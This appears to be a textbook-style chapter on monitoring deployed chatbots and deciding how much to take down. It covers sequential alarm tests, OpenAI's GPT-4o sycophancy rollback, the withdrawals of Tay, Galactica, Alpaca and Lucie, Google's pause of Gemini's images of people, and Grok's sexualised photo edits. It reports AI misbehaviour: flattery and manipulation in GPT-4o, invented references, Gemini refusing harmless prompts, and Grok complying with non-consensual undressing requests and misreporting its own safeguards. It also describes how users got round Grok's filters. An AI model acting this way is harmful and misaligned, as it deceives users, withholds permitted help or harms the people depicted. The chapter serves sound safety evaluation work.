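1. The lab chooses a normal rate and a rate that would require action. Here they are two and six incidents a week.
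2. It chooses how often it can tolerate each mistake. Here it accepts a 1 percent chance of acting when the rate is really two, and a 10 percent chance of declaring all well when the rate is really six.
3. At each check, it works out how many times more probable the incidents so far would be at six a week than at two. After *x* incidents in *t* weeks, this ratio is 3^*x* × e^(−4*t*). Every incident triples it, and every week that passes divides it by about 55.
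4. The lab acts if the ratio reaches 0.90/0.01, which is 90. It declares all well if the ratio falls to 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. In between, it keeps watching.

Eight incidents in the first week give a ratio of about 120, so the lab acts. Seven give a ratio of about 40, so the lab waits, even though seven would have set off the simple weekly alarm. The lab can calculate the limits in advance and post them.

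| Time since the test began | Act if total incidents reach | Declare all well if total is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | Too early |
| 3 days | 6 | Too early |
| 1 week | 8 | 1 |
| 2 weeks | 12 | 5 |
| 3 weeks | 16 | 8 |

The test takes longer when the higher rate is closer to the normal rate. Reinders, Kieschke and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential tests for monitoring methods to detect elevated incidence*, simulated the use of Wald's test to look for cancer clusters in 388 districts of Lower Saxony, Germany. For mesothelioma, which averaged about one case per district every two years, a test for a doubled risk took 24 years on average to produce a result, and a test for 1.5 times the normal risk took 52 years. A lab with two incidents a month will also wait a long time for an answer if it wants to detect a small increase.

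Wald's test also assumes that the rate stays constant. If Heron runs well for ten days and then breaks, the good days offset the later failures and delay the alarm. A common remedy is to keep a running score that never falls below its starting point, so that a good stretch can't offset later failures. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring a released model as a problem of detecting a change quickly without too many false alarms. A lab that instead restarts Wald's test after every all-clear takes on a new 1 percent risk of a false alarm each time.

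More incidents don't always mean a worse model. If Heron's traffic doubles, four incidents a week become normal. Closer scrutiny can also raise the count. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes how monitoring one group of patients more closely can make a drug look more dangerous, because doctors find more of the harm that was already there. Similarly, after a newspaper article about Heron, thousands of people may go looking for bad answers and report them, and many may report the same one. Reinders and colleagues conclude that an alarm should only be the start of an investigation. While investigating a chatbot, the lab can restrict or pause it.

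### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI had far more data than any university lab, but it still released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that it had to undo within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for AI models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. OpenAI explained what happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

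Before launch, OpenAI ran the update on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good, including on tests of behaviour. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

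The only warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh a few experts' impressions against good metrics. It launched the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

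The launch began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT kept running throughout, and GPT-4o remained in use until OpenAI later retired it for other reasons.

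In its first post-mortem, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

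User feedback missed most of BlenderBot 3's failures. It made GPT-4o's flattery look like an improvement, because people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI had trained the update partly on such ratings and then used similar ratings to help evaluate it. A larger A/B test would not have exposed the problem, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked being flattered.

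OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as sycophancy and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test results were good. It said it would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes offer a new model to volunteers first for feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effects to be small.

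Neither post-mortem states how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update, which observation led to the rollback decision on Sunday, or who made that decision. The stated reason is still believable, since OpenAI admitted to overruling its own testers, but outsiders can't use the account to work out what level of sycophancy would trigger the next rollback.

The promise to act on testers' impressions will also be hard to keep, because many updates that turn out to be harmless probably feel slightly off to experts. A small lab could make the rule easier to apply by asking testers to name a specific worry and then building a quick test for it. In this case, the test could have been to describe the same hundred bad ideas to the old and new versions and count how many each praised.

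## Finding the cause: four chatbots taken down within days

Once a group knows that its model is failing, it needs to find out why, because the cause determines how much it has to take down. It can remove a faulty button from a web page in an hour, but retraining a model may take months. Four groups took down their chatbots within about eight days of launch: Microsoft (Tay, 2016), Meta (Galactica, 2022), Stanford University (Alpaca, 2023), and the French company Linagora (Lucie, 2025). All four chatbots gave wrong or offensive answers, but for different reasons, and a smaller step than taking down the whole chatbot might have been enough for some of them.

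None of the groups said how often its chatbot had failed. The evidence consists of the answers that users published, the groups' statements, and what the groups did next.

### Tay

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search engine team built Tay, a chatbot with the manner of a young American woman, to study conversation. Tay went live on 23 March 2016 on Twitter, where anyone could write to it and its replies were public. Its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

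Microsoft's explanation shifted over the next two days. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that on Thursday a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He still described a "coordinated attack", but added that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. Lee called this a critical oversight and took responsibility for not foreseeing it, but did not identify the vulnerability.

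Tay's repeat function was probably the cause of its hateful tweets. A user could tell Tay to repeat something, and Tay would post it publicly. The technology news site Neowin reports that users dictated some shockingly hateful tweets this way, and that people then shared Tay's tweets widely without their context. Readers could therefore mistake a dictated slur for one Tay had generated itself.

The number of attackers makes little difference to this fault, since a single user could have dictated a slur for the account to publish. Coordination may explain why so many hateful tweets appeared in one day, but not why a Microsoft account published whatever strangers typed. The spokesperson's statement left out the part that Microsoft controlled, and Lee's apology partly corrected this.

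The repeat function can't explain all the tweets either. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. eWeek also describes Tay as parroting people at first and later generating offensive remarks itself. Tay may have learned these remarks from hostile users that day or from its original training data. Microsoft did not publish enough for outsiders to tell which, or to know whether its engineers built the repeat function on purpose. If Tay did learn from its users, the attackers used it the way its website had invited everyone to.

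Marty Wolf, Keith Miller and Frances Grodzinsky argued in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017) that the failure was foreseeable. They concluded that developers have an extra duty of care when they expose the public to software that changes in response to its users. Such software is harder to test than an ordinary program because a test before launch covers only the version from before users started teaching it.

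Microsoft had some grounds for confidence. Lee wrote that the company had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay. It had also released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that millions of young Chinese people exchanged messages with XiaoIce, often when they were heartbroken or had lost a job. But people who confide in a chatbot have no wish to embarrass it, so XiaoIce's popularity was weak evidence about how Tay would cope with people who were trying to. Microsoft could hardly have predicted everything Tay might learn from strangers over a year, but it could have found the problem with the repeat function before launch by having a tester type a slur.

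Taking Tay down completely was still reasonable. Switching off the repeat function would have stopped the dictated tweets but not the Holocaust denial, and Microsoft could not have known within hours how much else Tay had learned. Tay ran only on Microsoft's own computers, so no copy stayed available to the public. Lee's apology does not name who decided to take Tay down.

Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. According to Wikipedia, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter on 30 March while testing it, and Tay posted about drugs before the company shut it down again.

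### Galactica

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica in mid-November 2022. It had trained the model on 48 million scientific articles, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022). Meta said the model could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge", and advertised uses including summarising research papers and solving equations, according to Vice.

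Scientists tested Galactica on subjects they knew. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that in every case its output was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Some of its articles attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, asked it about their own fields and found that it used the right jargon but mixed up the details of related algorithms. Other users got it to write scientific-looking papers on the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass.

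Galactica also returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS", as the computer scientist Willie Agnew pointed out. It would still generate text that recommended eating glass. Vice thought automated filters were the likely reason for the empty results. If so, Meta could probably have adjusted them in a day or two without changing the model.

The invented papers were a much harder problem. A language model learns to produce text that resembles its training text, and a false reference with a plausible author, title and year closely resembles a real one. Ng explains that a model can therefore do well in training while making up facts, and that in 2022 researchers had no clear technical path to a more factual model. Galactica could recite famous equations and predict the products of some chemical reactions, but its users had no easy way to tell which answers to trust. Snoswell and Burgess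 accepted that it might serve experts as "a fancy autocomplete", but argued that a tool for explaining science is useless if only an expert can check its explanations.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the users. After the demo closed, he tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" This criticism is fair to the people who asked about the benefits of eating glass, but not to Black, Snoswell and Burgess, who asked for the kind of scientific explanation that Meta had advertised.

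According to Ng, LeCun also made a better argument, that people had long worried about misuse of large language models and it mostly hadn't happened. This is a reasonable reply to the fear that fraudsters would flood journals with fake papers, but it doesn't address the worry that an honest student would believe a false summary. The demo was up too briefly to show how common either problem would be.

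Ng supported the researchers and objected to the vitriol against them, but wished Meta had assessed the benefits and harms more thoroughly before opening the demo, perhaps through limited-access trials. Ng also thought distrust of Meta had made the reaction harsher, since Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and met little criticism. If Ng is right, a model with the same faults from a better-liked company might not have been taken down.

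Meta gave almost no reason in its official statement, which it published through its Papers with Code project. It thanked the community for its feedback and announced that "we" had "paused the demo for now", without setting a date or condition for a return. The demo never came back, so the pause was in practice a withdrawal. Ng credits the paper's authors with the decision, while Vice attributes it to Meta, and the "we" in the statement is compatible with both.

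Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, gave a fuller account on X a year later. Taylor wrote that the team had only eight people, was overstretched, and had put a base model online without proper checks. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained further to answer questions. The site warned several times about hallucination, the tendency of language models to generate false statements that sound confident. But it also presented the team's vision for Galactica, and Taylor thought this had led people to treat a research demo as a product.

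Taylor's explanation fits the evidence better than LeCun's. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica came down. ChatGPT also invented references, but it stayed up. One likely reason is that OpenAI presented it as a general chatbot rather than a source of scientific knowledge. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT much more thoroughly to answer questions and decline harmful requests, which may also have helped it stay up.

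Meta kept the models available for researchers who wanted to study them or reproduce the paper's results. Closing the demo protected casual users from false summaries, but it did much less to stop a determined fraudster, who could still run Galactica on other computers.

### Alpaca

Five doctoral students and three faculty members at Stanford built Alpaca. They started from the smallest version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released to researchers, and trained it further on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written. The data and training together cost less than $600. In a blind comparison by the five students, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times.

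Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues opened a public demo on 13 March 2023 and closed it on 21 March. In a short notice added to their launch post, *Alpaca*, they wrote that the demo had mostly met its goal of making their research accessible. They were ending it "given the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters".

Reporters gave a different reason. Gizmodo's headline was *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs*, but the statement quoted in the article does not mention hallucinations. Gizmodo also acknowledged that there was "no word about exactly what went wrong".

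Hallucination is an unlikely explanation because the team had disclosed it on the first day and the problem had not changed by 21 March. The launch post describes it as a common failure of Alpaca and includes an example in which the chatbot names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although it had not been the capital since 1974. The phrase "content filters" doesn't seem to be a euphemism for hallucinations either, because the demo's filter was an OpenAI service that screened for content OpenAI's policies defined as harmful and would not have caught a wrong capital city.

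The hosting costs are plausible. Training took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100, or at most about $4 per processor per hour. At that price, running one processor costs up to $100 a day, or up to $800 for eight days, which is more than the team had spent on making the model. A demo that drew worldwide attention probably needed several processors.

The team published no examples of what got past its filters, so outsiders can't check that reason. The reason is consistent with the team's warning in the launch post that it had not designed adequate safety measures and that Alpaca was not ready for general use. But that warning raises the question of why the team opened the demo to everyone.

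The claim about the goal is only partly convincing. At launch, Taori and colleagues had set a more demanding goal, which was for users to find and flag unexpected failures so that the team could improve its evaluations. The closing notice mentions only making the research accessible, which a week of publicity can achieve, and doesn't describe what users had flagged. But the team does seem to have finished with Alpaca. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the faculty members, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that there were no current plans to scale up the model or make more datasets like it.

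The team left the 52,000 examples online, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't complained, since these would have been the obvious thing to remove. Outsiders might also suspect legal pressure because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models, and Meta's licence for LLaMA forbade commercial use.

The training code stayed up too. By early April users had copied it more than 2,400 times on GitHub, The Stanford Daily reports, and a Stanford graduate had published a variant called Alpaca-LoRA, which had its own public demo and could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card. Stanford's demo had included a watermark, a statistical pattern that helps others detect that a model wrote the text. As the launch post had anticipated, people who trained their own version could leave out the watermark and the filter. The takedown ended Stanford's costs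 and its responsibility for the demo, but it barely reduced the public's access to such a model.

### Lucie

Linagora, an open-source software company, opened its chatbot Lucie to the public at lucie.chat on Thursday 23 January 2025. It had developed Lucie with OpenLLM-France, a consortium that includes public research bodies, and with money from the French state's France 2030 investment programme. The trial was due to last a month, according to Le Bonbon's *"Lucie," the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025), but Linagora closed the site on Saturday 25 January.

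Users had spent the two days posting Lucie's mistakes. *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule* (Guy, 2025) reports that Lucie described cow's eggs as a healthy food and said the square root of a goat was one. It also calculated 5 × (3 + 2) as 17. *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul* (Sugy, 2025) adds that the chatbot estimated the weight of the holes in a Gruyère cheese at 10 to 20 grams, and that it would talk like Adolf Hitler if asked politely.

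Most of these were trick questions, which a useful chatbot can still get wrong. The error in the sum is more serious because Lucie's answer is the one a pupil gets by ignoring the brackets, and many people believed Lucie was about to enter French schools. An X account run by the education ministry had announced the launch and said that Lucie should be adapted for education during 2025. The developers told the press that the ministry was not yet a partner in the project, but the state funding terms did require Linagora to concentrate on educational uses.

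In an unusually frank statement on Saturday evening, quoted by Sugy, Linagora admitted that it had known Lucie's reasoning was unsatisfactory and that it should have told users. The company had wrongly thought that Lucie could go online with only part of its training in following instructions. It called the launch premature and wrote that it had got carried away by enthusiasm. It had also hoped to collect conversations for further training, because it had less French material than the large American companies had in English.

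Technical documents support this account. Chatbot makers usually train a model in three steps. It first learns to predict the next word, then learns from examples of instructions and answers, and finally learns which of several possible answers people prefer. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, published in March by Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025), confirms that Lucie had not had the last step. It also calls the instruction-following versions demonstrations and acknowledges that Lucie was weak at mathematics. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Lucie-7B* warns that the underlying model may produce offensive text and advises users to reduce this with further training.

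The statement Linagora made after the failure is less convincing where it describes Lucie as an academic research project in its early stages. Three weeks earlier, Linagora had announced a logo inspired by Marianne, the symbol of the French Republic, and by the actress Scarlett Johansson. The logo's blue, white and red shawl was meant to show Lucie's "sovereign French personality". Few academic research projects have such a logo, and the public could reasonably have expected a finished product.

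Michel-Marie Maudet, Linagora's general director, told CNN that the team would update the model and test it privately before reopening it to the public. The European Open Source AI Index dates a new instruction-following version to February 2025. The consortium later built a successor, Luciole, and this time also trained it on preferred answers, according to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1*.

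Closing the website did not remove the model. The underlying model's weights had probably been public before the chatbot opened, and the consortium's Hugging Face page, OpenLLM-France's *Lucie LLM*, still offers them along with the training data and the February version. Anyone with a suitable computer can still run Lucie.

Linagora's frankness did not end the criticism. On 4 February the opposition politician Lionel Tivoli submitted a question to the government, *Intelligence artificielle* (2025), in which he called Lucie a fiasco and a waste of public money. He asked whether the state would end its partnerships with the company. The site had closed ten days earlier, so his question can't have caused the closure.

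### Four causes and what would have fixed them

| Chatbot | Trigger | Who decided | Stated reason and how well it fits | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Hateful tweets within hours of launch | Microsoft | A coordinated attack on a vulnerability. Believable, but dictated tweets were only part of the problem | Nothing |
| Galactica | Criticism from scientists | Meta or the paper's authors | "Feedback", with no further reason | Models and code |
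| Alpaca | No single known event | The research team | Goal mostly achieved, hosting costs and poor filters. Costs are believable, and the filter problems are impossible to check | Code and training data |
| Lucie | Mockery on social media | Linagora | A premature launch without proper warnings. Fits well | Weights and training data |

These cases involve four causes: a fault in the model, a fault in the interface around it, a false description of the product, and a team that cannot continue. Most of the chatbots had more than one. A group can often tell the causes apart with a few quick checks. Suppose users complain that Heron, the invented chatbot, gives dangerous advice about medicines.

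1. The lab sends the same questions directly to the model, without the web page, its hidden instructions or its filters. If the dangerous advice stops, the interface is at fault.
2. If the advice continues, the lab compares the demo page with what it trained and tested Heron to do. If the page offers medical help and nobody ever tested Heron on medicine, the description is at fault.
3. If the lab did prepare Heron for medical questions and it still gets them wrong, the model is at fault.
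4. In every case, the lab asks who will make the repair and by when. If nobody can, the team is unable to carry on, however small the fault.

The checks can reveal several causes at once. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical answers and its page also describes it falsely, the lab should block medical questions while it rewrites the page.

Of the four chatbots, Tay had the clearest fault in its interface. Microsoft could have switched off the repeat function and made Tay's replies private, so that only the person who provoked an offensive reply would see it. If Tay had also learned bad behaviour during the day, Microsoft could have restored the copy from the morning of the launch and turned off its learning. None of this would have fixed anything offensive that Tay had absorbed before launch, and Microsoft would have needed to pause Tay for at least a few days to find out whether it had absorbed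 any.

Lucie's main fault was in the model, which had not finished its training. Linagora could not roll back to an earlier version because this was the first public one. A private test, which Maudet chose afterwards, was the best remedy short of withdrawal. If Linagora had started with a few hundred registered volunteers, it could still have collected conversations to train on, and the volunteers would have reported the answer about cow's eggs as a bug. Linagora could also have passed sums to a calculator program, which would have fixed the arithmetic without retraining.

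Much of the damage from Galactica came from how Meta described it. Meta could have stopped presenting it as a model that reasons about scientific knowledge and offered it to researchers as an experiment in predicting scientific text. More warnings would probably not have been enough, since the site already had several and people believed the promises instead. Meta had used a plainer description for BlenderBot 3, the research chatbot it kept online that same year.

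When someone copies a false summary into an essay, the essay's readers don't see the description on the web page, however good it is. Galactica therefore also needed a change to its output. A program could have looked up every reference in a database of real papers and deleted the ones it couldn't find. This would have removed the invented papers, but not the confused explanations that Snoswell and Burgess received.

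The Stanford team seems to have been unable, or at least unwilling, to keep paying for Alpaca and repairing its filters. It could have cut costs by limiting the number of users per day or opening the demo for only a few hours at a time, or it could have asked a company with more money to host the demo. But none of these measures would have repaired the filters, and a new host would have needed people to work on them. Closing the demo was a sensible choice for a team of eight with other research to do. If the launch post had announced a closing date, reporters would have had less reason to look for a breakdown.

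## Removing a function or the whole model: image generators

Tay, Galactica, Alpaca and Lucie were all taken offline entirely. A company can sometimes switch off one function instead and leave the rest of the chatbot running, as Google did in February 2024 when it stopped Gemini from drawing people. In January 2026 the social network X and its parent company, xAI, tried several narrower steps with their chatbot Grok, which was undressing people in photographs when users asked. After each step, reporters and researchers found that Grok would still do it somewhere.

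### How much to switch off

| Step | How quickly it works | What it leaves open | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block certain prompts | Minutes for a list of banned words, days or weeks for a new safety classifier | Rewordings, and requests whose meaning lies in an attached picture | Ask someone who hasn't seen the filter to get around it, and check that harmless requests still work |
| Remove a function | Minutes | The same function in another app or in the API | Request it from a new account by every route |
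| Limit it to some users | Minutes to hours | Everyone who still has access | Measure how often the model fails for those users |
| Limit it by country | Hours | Users who disguise their location, and users abroad | Connect from inside the country |
| Stop the whole service | Minutes | Outputs that people have saved or posted, and any public weights | Try every address and old access key from outside |

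These are rough times, and they assume that engineers gave each function its own switch before launch.

Restricting part of an image generator disrupts users less than shutting it down, but it needs more testing. After a full shutdown, a lab can confirm within minutes that the service no longer responds. If it blocks only some prompts, it has to show that its filter will also catch requests nobody has written yet.

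Country limits don't fully protect the people in photographs, because the block depends on where the user is. Someone in a country that allows fake nudes can still use a photograph to make one of a woman who lives where the law forbids it.

If a lab doesn't know which requests cause a failure, it should usually turn the function off while it builds a filter, because otherwise the public would be testing each version of the filter.

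### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added an image generator to the Gemini app at the start of February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were angrily sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and it also seemed to refuse to draw white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, Google first promised a fix and then paused the function. The pause began on Thursday 22 February and left the rest of Gemini running.

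The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of Google Search, gave two causes for what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because people anywhere in the world might ask for a picture of football players, but the tuning had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

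The tuning explains the soldiers and the Vikings well. A generator that varies the ethnicity of "a soldier" needs a way to treat "a German soldier in 1943" differently. A tester could have found this problem in an afternoon with a list of 20 historical groups.

Caution is a weaker explanation for the refusals. Raghavan gave "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog" as prompts that should both work. If Gemini had simply been too cautious about ethnicity, it should have refused both about equally often, but the complaints were about refused requests for white people. Perhaps the model had learned to treat those requests as probably racist. Or perhaps it refused both kinds of request and users shared only the refusals that annoyed them. Google could have settled this by publishing the two refusal rates.

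Raghavan also wrote that the model grew more cautious "over time". A model doesn't do this by itself, so somebody must have changed it or its filters, but he did not say what changed. He also did not say whether the tuning had altered the model or only added words to users' prompts, a change Google could have undone in a day.

Removing the whole function was sensible because the same fault could spoil a picture of almost any group in history. Blocking the words "Nazi" and "Viking" would have dealt with only the examples that people had shared. Limiting the function to subscribers or certain countries would not have made the pictures more accurate.

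Raghavan promised significant improvements and extensive testing before the function returned, but gave no date. Google began restoring it about six months later, at the end of August 2024, with a newer image model and at first only for paying users.

### Grok's edits of real photographs

On X, users can reply to anyone's photograph, tag Grok's public account and ask for a change, and the account posts the edited picture in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making and spreading such an image now takes one step on X instead of the previous four, which were finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the picture in private and posting it somewhere else.

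xAI gave all users image editing in December 2025. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests exploded. Three groups estimated the scale from public posts.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, analysed 20,000 images that the account posted between 25 December and 1 January. A Google model classified the images, and Bouchaud checked 100 by hand. About 53 percent of the 20,000 showed people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing, and most of those people were women.

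Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 percent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

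The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images of men, women or children over 11 days, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes. It classified 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

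None of the three groups measured consent, and some of the images probably showed people who had asked for them or who did not exist, so the number of victims is unknown. If only a tenth of the 1.8 million images showed real women who had not agreed, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days.

### What X announced and what testers found

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's account had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The chatbot may well have generated this text itself, in which case the post was not evidence that anyone was fixing the lapses.

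X took its first clear step on 8 January (9 January in Europe), when it began letting only paying subscribers request images from the public account. The number of images fell sharply. But paying users had made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), so X had excluded most of the requesters but left the capability in place. A spokesperson for the British prime minister complained that X had turned creating unlawful images into "a premium service". X argued that it could hold paying users accountable.

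By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10 percent of the account's images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal clothing, which suggests that X had also begun to block some requests.

X announced further limits on the evening of 14 January. It said it had taken "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X said it would also block pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such pictures were illegal.

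These limits were narrower than they sounded because neither covered Grok's own website or app. People could also reach Grok's image tools by tagging its public account on X or by using the Grok tab on X's website or app. The new editing block covered only the public account, while the country block covered the account and the tabs. The next day, Grok's website readily made a picture of Musk in a bikini and would also remove the bikini, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*.

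Other testers found more gaps. Conger and colleagues report that Grok's public account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A reporter who uploaded photographs of himself found that Grok readily undressed men and that its website did not require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

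Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes the most careful early test, in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often added that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. With so few requests, the drop from 82 to 67 percent could easily be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or very similar request, so developers could clearly make a chatbot refuse them.

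On 19 January, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Grok's response to a reporter the next day was that users could not reliably generate naked or half-naked images with it, according to Desmarais (2026), *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards comes from its training and instructions, and may be wrong about whether they work.

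All these tests took place within two weeks of the announcement, when X may still have been making repairs. Fontana and colleagues studied later replies, from 19 February to 27 March, but only from the public account, where X's restrictions were strongest. They collected about two million conversations, of which 50,041 contained a Grok image they could still analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised edits of real people that Grok had made at a user's request. One of the researchers read all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041. The figure drops to 2.94 percent without the 57 cases in which users said they were the person in the picture.

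The 65 percent and 3 percent figures aren't directly comparable, because the January estimates counted every sexualised picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person. Their count also missed private conversations and already deleted images. Still, it shows that for at least five weeks, some requests got through on the route the restriction was meant to cover.

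Many of the requests would have passed a filter for sexual words. In 28 percent of the confirmed cases, users asked for a specific costume, typically by attaching a picture of it and asking Grok to put it on the person. Others asked for several small changes, such as a shorter hem and then a different pose. Only 5 percent asked for swimwear, the example X had named in its announcement. A filter has to compare the finished picture with the original to catch such requests.

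Nine users were responsible for a fifth of the cases. X had defended its paywall as a way to hold abusers accountable, and it could easily have started by closing those nine accounts. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* recommends clear penalties for repeat offenders.

### Testing a restriction

A lab needs both staged requests, like those the Reuters reporters made, and data on real outputs, like those Fontana and colleagues studied. Staged requests show what users can still get the model to do, while a random sample of real outputs shows how often they do so and may reveal tricks the testers hadn't thought of. After the January restrictions, X could have pointed to the sharp fall on the public account while two thirds of the staged requests to the chatbot still succeeded.

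Suppose the Heron lab offers photo editing and has just blocked sexualised edits. It could test the block as follows.

1. List every route to the function, including the API and old test pages, and try each one with a free account, a paid account and no account.
2. Use photographs of adult colleagues who have agreed, both men and women. Nobody should test with pictures of children, since making such an image is a crime in many countries even as a test.
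3. Have someone who did not build the filter write the requests, including some that never mention clothing.
4. Repeat each request many times.
5. Read a random sample of real outputs a week later, and again after each update to the model.

The lab should publish which routes it tested. X's statement about "the Grok account" was easy to read as a statement about Grok.

### Where the case stands

Some governments moved faster than the companies. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. The blocks also cut off people who used Grok to look things up. France, Britain and California opened investigations in the first two weeks of January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

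Social Media Today reports that, months after the restrictions, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to images and videos on Grok's website. WIRED found that dozens led to sexualised content, some of it made without the subject's consent. Musk has defended part of what Grok allows. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, Grok is supposed to permit "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". That rule works only if the software can distinguish imaginary people from real ones, and even the human annotators in Fontana and colleagues' study sometimes disagreed about whether a person was real.

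In July 2026 xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was itself facing lawsuits that blamed it as Grok's maker. Virginia and Oregon each filed another on 23 November. Virginia argues that X's January statements about its safeguards were false or misleading, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Both states rely heavily on news reports, so their lawsuits add little evidence about how well the restrictions worked.

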